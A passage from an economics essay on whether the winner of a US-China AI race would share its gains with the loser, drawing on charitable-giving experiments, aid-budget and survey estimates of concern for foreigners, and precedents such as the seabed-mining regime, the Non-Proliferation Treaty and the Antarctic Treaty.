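People are more generous when they can promise now and pay later, as governments would under a treaty. In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving* (2016), 31% of people agreed to give five dollars to charity immediately, while 46% of a separate group agreed to give the same amount in a week. An earlier field experiment by Anna Breman found a similar pattern.

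Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that many of these people want to stay free to change their minds rather than bind themselves, because they feel the benefit of giving and its cost at different times. They feel relief or satisfaction as soon as they say yes to a fundraiser, but feel the cost when they pay.

Suppose that a donor gains 10 points from saying yes and loses 10.5 from parting with the money, and that she counts next week's losses at 90% of their value. She refuses to give today, because she would lose half a point overall. She agrees today to give next week, because that later loss counts as only 9.45 points now. But she knows that if someone asked her again next week, she would refuse. She therefore prefers an arrangement that lets her change her mind, since by then she will already have enjoyed saying yes and would rather avoid the payment.

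Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked people to decide in advance about a later gift and then to decide again when the date came. People also chose whether the earlier decision would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being the one that counted. Among those whose decisions were inconsistent over time, 40% agreed in advance to give, would not give when asked on the spot, and wanted the flexibility to change their minds. Only 12% made the same decisions but wanted to be held to their agreement. Another 20% planned not to give and wanted to be held to that plan, but were tempted into giving when asked on the spot.

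In another experiment, people could pledge a future gift but had to confirm it later. The results were consistent with the predictions that some people would pledge to escape the pressure of the moment and then fail to confirm, and that thanking people for a pledge would make them less likely to drop it.

A government that signs a treaty to share the gains from AI is in a similar position. It receives praise when it signs, but a later government may have to pay. If praise is its main motive, it will prefer vague terms and an easy exit. A sincere government may also want an exit clause in case circumstances change, so the clause does not prove bad faith. Some people in the experiment wanted flexibility in case their circumstances changed, and they were more likely to report that they had since resolved their doubts about giving.

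A treaty also differs from charity in that each side gets a promise in return. A government that wants insurance needs its rival's promise to be binding, and it can usually get this only by accepting the same terms. Its willingness to put something valuable in escrow when it signs would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than the size of the share it promises.

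## What surveys and aid budgets reveal about concern for foreigners

People in experiments promise more than they later pay, so this section compares what countries give with what their citizens say they would give. Most examples so far have used an altruism weight α of 0.01, which was not based on data. Aid budgets suggest that this weight is about right for poor foreigners, and surveys suggest a much higher one, but neither measures concern for a defeated rival.

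### What an aid budget implies

In May 2002 the rock star Bono and the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, toured Africa together and disagreed in public at each stop. Bono wanted rich countries to give far more, while O'Neill argued that waste and corruption had kept much of the existing aid from reducing poverty. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, tried to put a number on their dispute. (A journal version followed in 2005.)

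They assume that a government sends money abroad until the last dollar does as much good there, by the government's own standards, as it would at home. In symbols,

value of a dollar at home = α × (1 − w) × value of a dollar abroad,

where w is the fraction of aid that the donor expects to go to waste. To estimate the value of an extra dollar in each place, they model taxes and incomes in 118 countries and adjust for living costs. In their main case, the dollar does nearly 290 times as much good in India as in the United States. The United States could send it and doesn't, so α × (1 − w) for an Indian must be about 1/290, or 0.0035. For an Ethiopian the figure is 0.0005, or one two-thousandth.

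These weights are tiny because actual aid is so small. A world tax system that weighted everyone equally would take $16,432 a year from the average American for people abroad. In 1998, the United States gave $33 in aid per American, or 0.10% of its national product.

Kopczuk and colleagues also report a much higher average weight of 0.16 across all foreigners, but this average includes a weight of 0.82 for the French, to whom the United States gives no development aid. For any country that receives no aid, including a rival, the method sets only an upper limit on the weight, and a weight of zero would fit the facts just as well.

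The estimates also depend heavily on how strongly the donor prefers equality. A less egalitarian welfare function raises the weight on an Indian to about 0.02, and a more egalitarian one lowers it to 0.0001. A more egalitarian donor thinks an extra dollar does more good in India, so its failure to send the dollar implies that it puts less weight on Indians.

### Indifference, waste or strategy

The calculation gives only the product of α and 1 − w, so it can't be used to decide between Bono's view and O'Neill's. Kopczuk and colleagues lean towards O'Neill's reading, in which the number is a measure of how much waste a donor must expect if it values foreigners as much as its own citizens. For aid to Ethiopia, the donor would have to believe that only one dollar in 2,000 reaches the people it is meant for.

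It is hard to believe that any finance ministry thinks that. If 5% of the money arrived, which is still very pessimistic, the weight on an Ethiopian would be 0.01. If half arrived, it would be 0.001. Fear of waste can therefore explain part of the gap, but some indifference must explain the rest.

The two readings lead to different predictions about an AI race. A defeated great power would probably still have engineers, hospitals and a working tax office, so it could use a transfer well. If the winner had limited its aid to Ethiopia only because it feared corruption, it would give more generously to the defeated power, but not if it had limited that aid because it didn't care.

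Some aid has little to do with altruism. Kopczuk and colleagues cite Alesina and Dollar's finding that political and strategic considerations shape where aid goes much more than the recipients' poverty or policies do. In 2025, for example, Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the main donor countries and EU institutions, more than all of the world's least developed countries together, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics.) European governments have an obvious interest in Ukraine's survival. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would need no allies, so it would not have this reason to help the loser when the loser needed it.

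### How fast a budget can fall

Aid from the main donor countries came to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. They spent about 13% of that on refugees within their own borders. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

Total aid fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. American aid fell by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the decline, and American aid to Ukraine fell by 91.1%. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their budgets. The world economy was growing at the time, so the donors were not giving less because they had become poorer. They had raised aid by about a third between 2019 and 2023, but by 2025 it was below its 2019 level. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

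A rival using these figures to forecast a gift would have done badly. Aid fell more in 2025 than the OECD had projected the year before, even though its projections draw on a survey of donors (OECD, 2026).

How far this undermines the voluntary gift depends on why governments give. Suppose a donor with 2,800 units per person raises a poorer country from 95 units per person to 100. With logarithmic utility, this implies that the donor gives the recipient's welfare 1/28 of the weight it gives its own. If that weight falls by only 2.5%, the donor raises the country to just 97.5, which halves its aid. The same change would cut the gift to a country ruined by losing the AI race by only about 2.5%, because nearly everything that country has would come from the gift. On this reading, aid budgets change by a much larger percentage than donors' concern for foreigners does.

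Governments may instead give a customary fraction of their income and enjoy the credit. This seems closer to how budgets work, since ministers argue about percentages of national income rather than the standard of living they want Ethiopians to reach. If so, American generosity really did fall by more than half in a year, and a gift after an AI race could halve as quickly.

### Dividing somebody else's money

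Surveys avoid the problem of waste by asking people directly. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, used the Gallup World Poll to question about 64,000 people in 60 countries, nearly all by telephone, in late 2020 and early 2021. Interviewers asked them to split all of a hypothetical $1,000, adjusted for national income, between two people with the same standard of living. In one question, the recipients were a random stranger from the respondent's own country and another from anywhere in the world.

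In the average country, people gave 37.5% of the money to the foreigner and the rest to the compatriot. If utility is logarithmic, the ratio of the two amounts equals the ratio of the two altruism weights, so a foreigner counts 0.6 times as much as a compatriot. This is more than 1,000 times the weight that Kopczuk and colleagues inferred for an Ethiopian.

The two numbers measure different things. Respondents could not keep any of the money, so someone who would never give away a dollar of their own could still split it equally. The question therefore measures how people divide their concern for others between compatriots and foreigners. A government that gave its citizens a weight of 1 would need this ratio to work out its weight on foreigners. But the money was hypothetical, and the question did not specify a particular foreigner.

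The figure of 0.6 also assumes that the recipients have no other income. If each already had $30,000, the average split would leave the compatriot with $30,625 and the foreigner with $30,375, and a logarithmic calculation would give the foreigner a weight of 0.99. It seems unlikely that people value foreigners almost as much as compatriots but divide the money so unequally because of the 1% difference. They were probably applying a rough sense of fairness to the $1,000 in front of them, which is a poor guide to how they would divide a prize a thousand times larger than their economy.

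Other answers in the survey were much less generous. Interviewers asked some people whether their government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 meant strong agreement, average answers ranged from about 1.3 to 1.7, even among those who shared most equally with strangers. People seem to want their governments to favor compatriots more than they do in their own choices.

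The survey also asked how people would divide money between a stranger and someone closer to them, such as a relative or neighbour. Across all questions, the average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, with the United States in the upper half. Differences between countries explained only about 8% of the variation between individuals, although some of the rest is measurement error. A change of leader could therefore matter more than which country wins.

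People in richer countries gave foreigners no larger a share than people in poorer ones, so the survey gives no reason to think wealth would raise a winner's α. Cappelen and colleagues find that people who have lived longer under democracy favour strangers somewhat more, and they tentatively suggest that democracy is part of the cause.

### Voters who would accept more than governments give

Other surveys ask people about specific policies they would have to pay for. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked 8,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain about a worldwide cap on carbon emissions. Companies would buy permits, and the proceeds would fund an equal payment to every adult on earth. The researchers told respondents that the average person in these countries would lose money. Even so, 54%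 of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported the scheme.

The researchers tested whether support for the scheme was sincere. In one experiment, respondents said only how many policies on a list they supported, which let them hide their opinion of any single policy, and support for the scheme did not fall. When respondents were asked whether they would sign a petition, with the results going to the president's office, support held up among Americans but fell by 7 points in Europe. Showing Americans a list of arguments, most of them against the scheme, reduced their support by 11 points.

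These tests make it unlikely that respondents lied outright, but they cannot show that people would accept the cost. In another test, respondents chose how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give to a poor person if they won. Europeans offered as much to an African as to a fellow citizen, while Americans offered an African 3 percentage points less. Only one of the thousands of respondents would win, so even offering the whole prize cost a respondent only a few cents on average.

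62% of respondents wanted their country to give more ordinary aid, but only 17% wanted this without conditions. Of those who set conditions, 73% wanted assurance that the money would reach people in need, which is O'Neill's worry, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too. The second condition could not be met after an AI race with one winner, since nobody else could match the winner's gift.

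*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports a similar majority in a poll of 14,150 people in 18 countries in early 2026. Among respondents in OECD countries, 73.5% supported giving 0.5% of national output as aid, about twice what donors gave in 2025. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, surveyed 12,001 people in eleven rich countries. When asked to divide the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave an average of 17.5% to public services in poor countries, slightly less than an equal share of 20%.

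Fabre's survey also helps to explain why governments ignore these majorities. When asked an open-ended question about their concerns, respondents most often mentioned the cost of living, and hardly any mentioned global inequality. Adding a cut in development aid to a political programme made people only 4 percentage points less likely to choose it, so a government can cut aid sharply and lose little support, even where most voters would prefer it to give more. The median respondent also underestimated compatriots' support for the climate scheme by 16 points, and politicians may be making the same mistake.

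Elections add to the uncertainty. Among Americans, 74% of Biden voters supported the climate scheme and 26% of Trump voters did.

### Poor strangers and powerful rivals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who are poor and threaten nobody. In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee used survey experiments with representative samples of Americans and Canadians to study how people weigh jobs at home against jobs in a trading partner. They argue that people discount foreigners' livelihoods more when they see trade as a competition. An AI race is a competition, so a weight on foreigners' welfare based on aid to Ethiopia may be much too high for a rival that nearly won the race.

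Americans disagree about how important it is for their country to lead the world in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% considered it extremely or very important, and 22% considered it not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans, 54% considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. In the same survey, 36% thought that China was ahead, and only 12% thought that the United States was. Voters who expect their country to lose have a selfish reason to want a treaty to share the gains, regardless of how they feel about the Chinese.

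Sharing AI's gains within a country is popular. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. For sharing across borders, the closest evidence is the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Most respondents (64%) said a global AI fund should serve the poorest regions first, even if AI had not caused their poverty. The most common reason for sharing AI's benefits, given by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. The sample was mostly young, urban and online, so it does not represent the world's population.

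None of these polls asked Americans about sharing with China, or Chinese people about sharing with the United States. Chinese answers to other questions give mixed evidence of generosity. China was among the least generous countries towards strangers in the Gallup survey, but 86% of Chinese respondents backed a global tax on millionaires to finance poor countries, compared with 53% of Americans, according to Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds*. Respondents may have expected foreign millionaires to pay much of the tax. A wish to help the poorest countries is also weak evidence of how a government in Beijing would treat a defeated America.

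### What a winner might hand over

The gift formula, in which the loser ends up with α^(1/γ) times as much as the winner, can also be used to infer α from incomes. If rich countries are content with the present gap between themselves and poor ones, α equals the ratio of poor to rich incomes, raised to the power γ. Fabre puts income per person in rich countries at 28 times that in low-income countries after adjusting for prices, and 68 times without the adjustment.

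| Curvature γ | α if the gap is 28 to 1 | α if the gap is 68 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |

The predicted gift doesn't depend on curvature, even though the weight varies enormously with it. A winner that tolerates a gap of 28 to 1 today would tolerate the same gap after the race and leave the loser with about 3.4% of the total. A gap of 68 to 1 would leave the loser with 1.4%. This removes one of the largest uncertainties in the earlier calculations, as long as γ stays the same when a government becomes a thousand times richer.

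The next table applies the range to the race for 10,000 units, assuming logarithmic utility. The Ethiopian row uses the ratio of about 300 to 1 between average American and Ethiopian consumption in the model by Kopczuk and colleagues. Their own weight of 0.0005 is lower because their main case uses a more sharply curved utility function.

| Evidence | α | Loser's units | Certainty equivalent of the race at even odds |
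|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for the loser | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Gap between the US and Ethiopia | 0.003 | 33 | 570 |
| Gap between rich and poor countries, 68 to 1 | 0.015 | 145 | 1,195 |
| Gap between rich and poor countries, 28 to 1 | 0.036 | 345 | 1,825 |
| Survey split between compatriot and foreigner | 0.6 | 3,750 | 4,841 |

The middle three rows are the most credible for a poor and harmless loser, because they are based on how governments spend their own money. They imply a weight between 0.003 and 0.036 and a gift between 0.3% and 3.5% of the prize. The 0.01 weight in the earlier examples falls within this range. If governments instead give their usual fraction of income, the 0.26% they gave in 2025 would add about 26 units to the loser's one unit.

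Even the smallest of these gifts would leave the loser better off than the 10 units it has today. The gifts would also weaken deterrence. To deter two countries with the same weight in this range from breaking an equal split, the chance of failure must be 12% to 18%, compared with 7.5% for two selfish countries.

Population also changes the result, because these estimates use income per person while the race model treats each country as a single unit. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If the winner tolerated a gap of 68 to 1 per person, a defeated China would receive about 556 units and a defeated United States about 37.

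These estimates extrapolate from aid budgets of a fraction of one per cent to a prize a thousand times the size of today's economy, and no donor has ever had to divide so much. A government that reluctantly gives foreigners 0.26% of a tight budget might willingly give 3% of an almost unlimited one, or it might find new uses for the money. It might also cut the share of a former enemy by anything up to 100%. A selfish country planning for defeat would be unwise to count on more than the bottom of the range. A treaty that transferred a tenth of the prize would give it about three times as much as the top of the range.

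## How countries have shared uncertain gains before

Every country already risks growing more slowly than its neighbours, and governments could insure one another against that risk even without AI. Economists have measured how much countries do this, and a few treaties have divided gains that no country could yet collect.

### How much countries insure one another

If two countries insured each other fully, they would pool their incomes, so their consumption would rise and fall together even when their output did not. Kehoe, Backus and Kydland (1991), in *International Real Business Cycles*, compared this prediction with the data and found instead that output generally moves more closely together across countries than consumption does.

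Regions within one country share risk much better. *Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing* (Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha, 1996) traces what happens when an American state's output grows faster or slower than that of the other states. Part of the shock never reaches residents' incomes, because people elsewhere own some of the state's businesses. Federal taxes and grants absorb a little more, and residents absorb some of the rest by saving or borrowing. The remainder changes their consumption. *Risk Sharing across U.S. States and EU Countries* (Gervais and Hosseini, 2022, updated March 2026) repeats the analysis with newer data and extends it to the European Union. The table shows the percentage of a shock that each channel absorbs.

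| | US states, 1963–1990 | US states, 1985–2022 | EU countries, 1995–2023 | US states, 2010–2019 | EU countries, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and capital markets | 39 | 59 | 7 | 42 | 3 |
| Government transfers | 13 | 8 | 1 | 7 | −1 |
| Saving and borrowing | 23 | 11 | 2 | 36 | 37 |
| Not absorbed | 25 | 22 | 91 | 15 | 61 |

Borrowers have to repay what they borrow, so borrowing cannot make up for a permanent loss such as losing an AI race. If borrowing is excluded, American states insured one another against 49% of a shock in the 2010s, and EU countries against about 2%. EU countries have a common court, a common budget and free movement of capital, so two rival powers with none of these presumably start with almost no insurance.

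The American insurance is mostly a by-product of who owns companies. When a state's output falls, profits fall by more than wages, and shareholders across the country bear the loss. Gervais and Hosseini attribute 85% to 93% of the capital-market channel to this effect. European profits behave similarly, but most shareholders live in the same country as the company. In Gervais and Hosseini's model, this difference in ownership accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the United States and the EU.

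The United States and China could in principle insure each other in the same way. If investors in each country owned half of the other's AI companies, both countries would share the profits whichever one won. But the US government restricts such investment in both directions, and the winner could confiscate the shares. The protection also fades over time. Capital markets absorb 49% of a shock to an American state in the first year (in data from 1998 onwards) but only 27% after four years, because wages catch up.

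### Income swaps that nobody traded

Governments or pension funds could also insure national incomes directly. Athanasoulis, Shiller and van Wincoop (1999), in *Macro Markets and Financial Security*, describe a market in which investors trade claims on a whole country's income, as they now trade claims on a company's profits. In the simplest case, two countries with the same size and prospects swap half of their future incomes. Neither pays the other at the start, and each can expect the same average income as before, with less risk.

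Growth is uncertain enough to make this attractive. In 1955, the usual indicators pointed to slightly slower growth in Thailand than in Uruguay. Over the next 35 years, Thai income per person rose by a factor of 5.1 relative to Uruguay's. Among rich countries, the unpredictable part of growth, relative to the world average, has a standard deviation of 16.4% over 35 years. In a broader group of 49 countries, it is 33%. In *World Income Components*, Shiller and Athanasoulis concluded that some of these markets might bring large gains, and thought a swap between the United States and Japan might be the best single contract.

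As of 1999, Athanasoulis and colleagues had found no evidence that such a market had ever existed. They suggest several reasons. Few people realise how much their own income depends on their country's long-run growth. Whoever creates a new market bears nearly all the cost, and competitors can copy it within months. New markets also fail easily. An American exchange opened a market in inflation futures in 1985, after inflation had already fallen, and trading had all but stopped a year later. In Brazil, where inflation was far less predictable, a similar market flourished until the government closed it.

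Two of their reasons apply directly to an AI treaty. A government that owes money when its economy does well has an incentive to under-report its growth. Argentina later provided an example. In 2005 it gave creditors securities that paid out when the economy grew fast enough, then changed how it calculated GDP, which put growth in 2013 just below the threshold. In 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The creditors could sue because English law governed the securities, but a country that lost the AI race would have no such court to turn to.

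The other reason is that the lucky side may refuse to pay. If two equally rich countries swapped half of their incomes and one then outgrew the other as Thailand outgrew Uruguay, the faster-growing country would owe about 40% of its national income every year. Athanasoulis and colleagues propose that participants post collateral, but concede the amount required could be too large for many people.

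Still, the absence of income swaps is weak evidence that governments would refuse to insure against losing an AI race. With logarithmic utility, a rich country would give up about 1.3% of its average income in the thirty-fifth year to remove the ordinary uncertainty about its growth, and a typical country in the broader group would give up about 5%. A country with the same utility and even odds of winning the race for 10,000 units would give up 98% of the average outcome to remove that risk. Governments may have ignored the smaller risk because insuring against it wasn't worth the trouble. But higher stakes would also increase the temptation to hide gains or refuse to pay.

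### Shares in the seabed, agreed before anyone could mine it

The closest precedent for dividing gains before anyone can obtain them is the agreement on mining lumps of metal from the ocean floor. In the 1960s the American geologist John Mero argued that the deep seabed could become a major source of the world's minerals. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, then asked the United Nations to declare these resources the "common heritage of mankind", according to a history by the United Nations (2017). The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds.

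In 1982 nobody knew what the seabed minerals would be worth, and metal prices had just collapsed. But governments knew whose companies would do the mining, because only a few industrial countries had the technology and capital. Mineral exporters such as Gabon expected to lose sales. The likely winners therefore had little to insure against, and they bargained with that in mind.

Part XI of the convention, which covers seabed mining, limited production and required companies to transfer technology to developing countries and to the Authority's own mining company. President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, describes how a new agreement met each American objection. The agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. Negotiators dropped the production limits and the compulsory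 transfer of technology, and they guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council. Any three members of a four-country group on the council could block most important decisions, and negotiators expected industrial countries to control two such groups. Qualified companies would receive contracts first come, first served. The UN General Assembly approved the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

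In the theory of self-enforcing agreements, a party tempted to leave receives just enough to make it stay. In the negotiations over the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the other countries made their concessions before the United States had committed itself. The Reagan administration had promised in 1982 to support ratification if its demands were met, and it expected the Senate to agree. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified the convention, which now binds 171 countries and the European Union.

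The United States also had an alternative in a 1980 law that lets American companies apply to mine the seabed in international waters. Congress meant the law to apply only while countries negotiated the convention, but it never expired. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up mining permits, and a January 2026 rule lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains. A day after the rule appeared, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The firm's other subsidiaries are exploring part of this area under contracts with the Seabed Authority.

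Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, mapped the claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that interests miners most. Companies have sought or obtained American rights to an area about half the size of what the Authority has assigned to contractors over 25 years. They filed most of these applications within a year and a half, and some cover areas that the Authority has reserved to benefit developing countries. Marine Technology News reported on November 9, in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), that the company expects the American government to decide on its application by mid-December.

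American officials argue that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the United States of putting its domestic law above international law. The United States never ratified a promise to share, so it isn't breaking one. As a leader, it obtained better terms, stayed outside the deal, and began to act alone once the minerals looked valuable.

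Nobody has yet gained from the minerals, because commercial mining has not begun anywhere. The Authority's members haven't settled how to share the proceeds. In July 2025 they asked for a plan for a Common Heritage Fund as "one of the possible ways" to distribute revenue, according to the International Seabed Authority. According to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), sharing was among the issues still open in March 2026, and that summer's annual session ended without any rules for commercial mining. By then more than 45 countries wanted a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

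The sums under discussion are also small. Bombaka and Tippet estimate in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that mining companies would keep about 98% of the revenue and that a typical African country would receive 0.49% of the Authority's royalties. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their study. But even under a much more generous estimate, countries would receive far less than the principle of "common heritage" seemed to promise in 1970. The principle was easy to accept because it didn't specify each country's share, and countries have respected it during decades when there was no mining revenue to share.

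Enforcement now depends mostly on ordinary legal and commercial risks. Conservation groups sued in September 2026 over the American government's handling of The Metals Company's application, and the Authority is investigating whether the firm's subsidiaries have broken their contracts. A mining company has to take these risks seriously because it needs investors, customers and secure rights to the minerals it extracts.

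### Civilian technology in exchange for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most successful example of leaders giving others something in return for staying behind. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. (Stafford and Trager's bargain between AI rivals is of the same kind.)

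The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, so these winners were known in advance. The benefits of civilian nuclear power were less certain, and many countries that signed have never built a reactor. For them, the main gain was probably the assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs.

The promise not to build weapons has held well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. Inspections, export controls and sanctions all helped, though American security guarantees to allies such as Germany and Japan may have mattered as much as the treaty did. Sharing technology was also risky, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that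 Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. They have cut their stockpiles greatly since the 1980s, but none of the five has given up its weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026. The five could inspect and punish weaker states, which had no way to do the same to them. In an AI treaty, the winner's promise would matter most, and the other countries would likewise have no way to inspect or punish the winner.

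### Leaving the question open

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The signatories left the continent undivided. The treaty lets countries keep their existing claims but bars new ones, and nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its position. Countries no longer had a reason to hurry, because building more bases could not improve their legal case.

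When countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, nobody knew whether Antarctica held minerals worth extracting, and nobody has extracted any since. All the signatories gained a continent without armies, where their scientists could work freely. Each can inspect any other's stations without warning, but the treaty has held for more than 60 years probably more because of the cold and the cost of working there than because of the inspections. When mining began to look possible, governments negotiated rules for it in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the parties banned mining instead, and from 2048 any of the treaty's full members can ask for a review of the ban.

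Countries could postpone deciding who owned Antarctica because the continent would still be there later. To postpone dividing AI's gains in the same way, they would have to stop AI from advancing, or at least stop advances from improving anyone's position. The second is much harder with AI than it was in Antarctica, because a lead in AI brings power whether or not a treaty recognises it.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

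In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed that companies receiving flu samples with pandemic potential would provide vaccines, medicines or other help in return.

That arrangement did not cover COVID-19, and governments that had supported sharing put their own citizens first once the emergency came. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. COVAX, the international programme for sharing them, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half. India, which was supposed to be the programme's largest supplier, suspended exports when its own epidemic worsened in early 2021.

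The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is an attempt to settle the exchange beforehand. Countries would share samples and genetic data quickly, and during a pandemic participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments, at least half of it as a donation. But the Assembly left the details to an annex for later negotiation. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex, and sixty of them must then ratify it, so there is no record of compliance to judge. The United States, home to many of the largest manufacturers, withdrew from the negotiations and then from the WHO itself.

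The agreement is better designed than a mere promise to be generous. Nobody knows where the next pandemic will start, so every country has some reason to want the others' samples, and a company that broke its contract could lose access to them. But the countries with large vaccine industries are already known, and they have less to gain from insurance. The agreement also gives the WHO no power to stop a government from blocking exports.

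### Donors who pay when conditions are broken

Foreign aid offers a test of the Samaritan's dilemma between countries. Donors often promise money on condition that a government carries out reforms. If it doesn't, they can enforce the condition only by withholding aid from people who need it.

In *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (2000), Jakob Svensson models a donor that cares about the poor in several countries. The donor would like to reward governments that make an effort. But once it sees the results, it prefers to send the money wherever need is greatest, and governments that foresee this make less effort. The poor can end up worse off than if the donor could have committed to rewarding effort.

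The record of conditional lending fits this prediction. The economist Paul Collier noted that Kenya had promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in about fifteen years, and had taken the money each time without making lasting changes. Svensson later reported no link between how far governments met their conditions and how much of the promised money they received.

Altruism is only one possible explanation. Aid officials often have to spend their budget or lose it, so they gain nothing by withholding a payment. Donors also keep paying governments that are useful allies. To deal with the budget problem, Svensson later proposed that a donor set aside a fixed sum for a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed. Money withheld from one government would go to poor people elsewhere, which should also make it easier for an altruistic donor to withhold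 payment.

His 2000 paper suggests handing part of the budget to an agency that cares less about poverty than the donor does, much like the ungenerous custodian who could manage an AI winner's gifts. The United States took a similar approach in 2004 when it created the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which chooses recipients by published scores for governance and economic policy. The corporation ended its programme in Madagascar after the 2009 coup. Such rules can make a threat to withdraw aid credible, but the people who lose the aid usually did not choose the government that broke the rules.

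Aid conditions test whether donors can bring themselves to stop paying, but they provide little evidence about whether a winner would start. Donors kept paying governments that broke their promises, yet the same donors cut their total aid by nearly a quarter in 2025. So an altruistic country may be unable to punish a particular cheat and still be an unreliable source of money.

### What a decisive advantage would change

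In each of these arrangements, the strongest party still needed something from the others, or the gains were too small to be worth disputing. Neither condition would hold for a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

| Arrangement | What has restrained the strongest party | After a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares in another country's companies | Courts and the wish to attract investors | The winner can seize the shares |
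| Seabed minerals | Low profits, lawsuits and the need for customers | The prize is enormous and the winner needs no customers |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Fear of other nuclear powers, but nobody can make the five disarm | The winner has no equal to fear |
| Antarctica | Little worth taking, and rivals who could respond | Rivals can't respond |
| Virus samples and vaccines | The need for samples in the next outbreak | The winner can take the samples or do without them |

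Past negotiations give more hope of reaching a deal than of enforcing one. The seabed and nuclear negotiators knew which countries were ahead, so the leaders had little reason to insure themselves against losing. The United States and China are closer in AI than the United States and Gabon were in seabed mining, and each has a real chance of losing. They should therefore want insurance more than the leaders in those negotiations did.

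However, countries would have to agree on AI much faster than they did on the Law of the Sea convention. They spent nine years negotiating that convention, and it came into force twelve years later. On the same timetable, an AI treaty whose negotiations began in 2027 would take effect in 2048.

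## Proposals now on the table

No such negotiations have begun, and as of early December 2026 no government had publicly offered a rival a share of its future proceeds from AI. Researchers, however, have made proposals ranging from aid for poor countries to a laboratory that the United States and China would own together. A proposal works as insurance only if it compensates whoever loses the race. It should also appeal to countries that don't care about each other's welfare, and give the winner a reason to keep paying.

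### What governments have offered

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Beijing in May that the United States and China can discuss AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. On the insurance argument, a leader should want a deal because it might lose its lead.

The two governments have so far agreed mostly to immediate exchanges. At their September summit they settled on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Either side can withdraw such a concession as soon as the other does, so neither has to trust a distant promise. On AI, Bessent said in November that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before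 release, while still competing for supremacy, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would not involve sharing the gains from AI.

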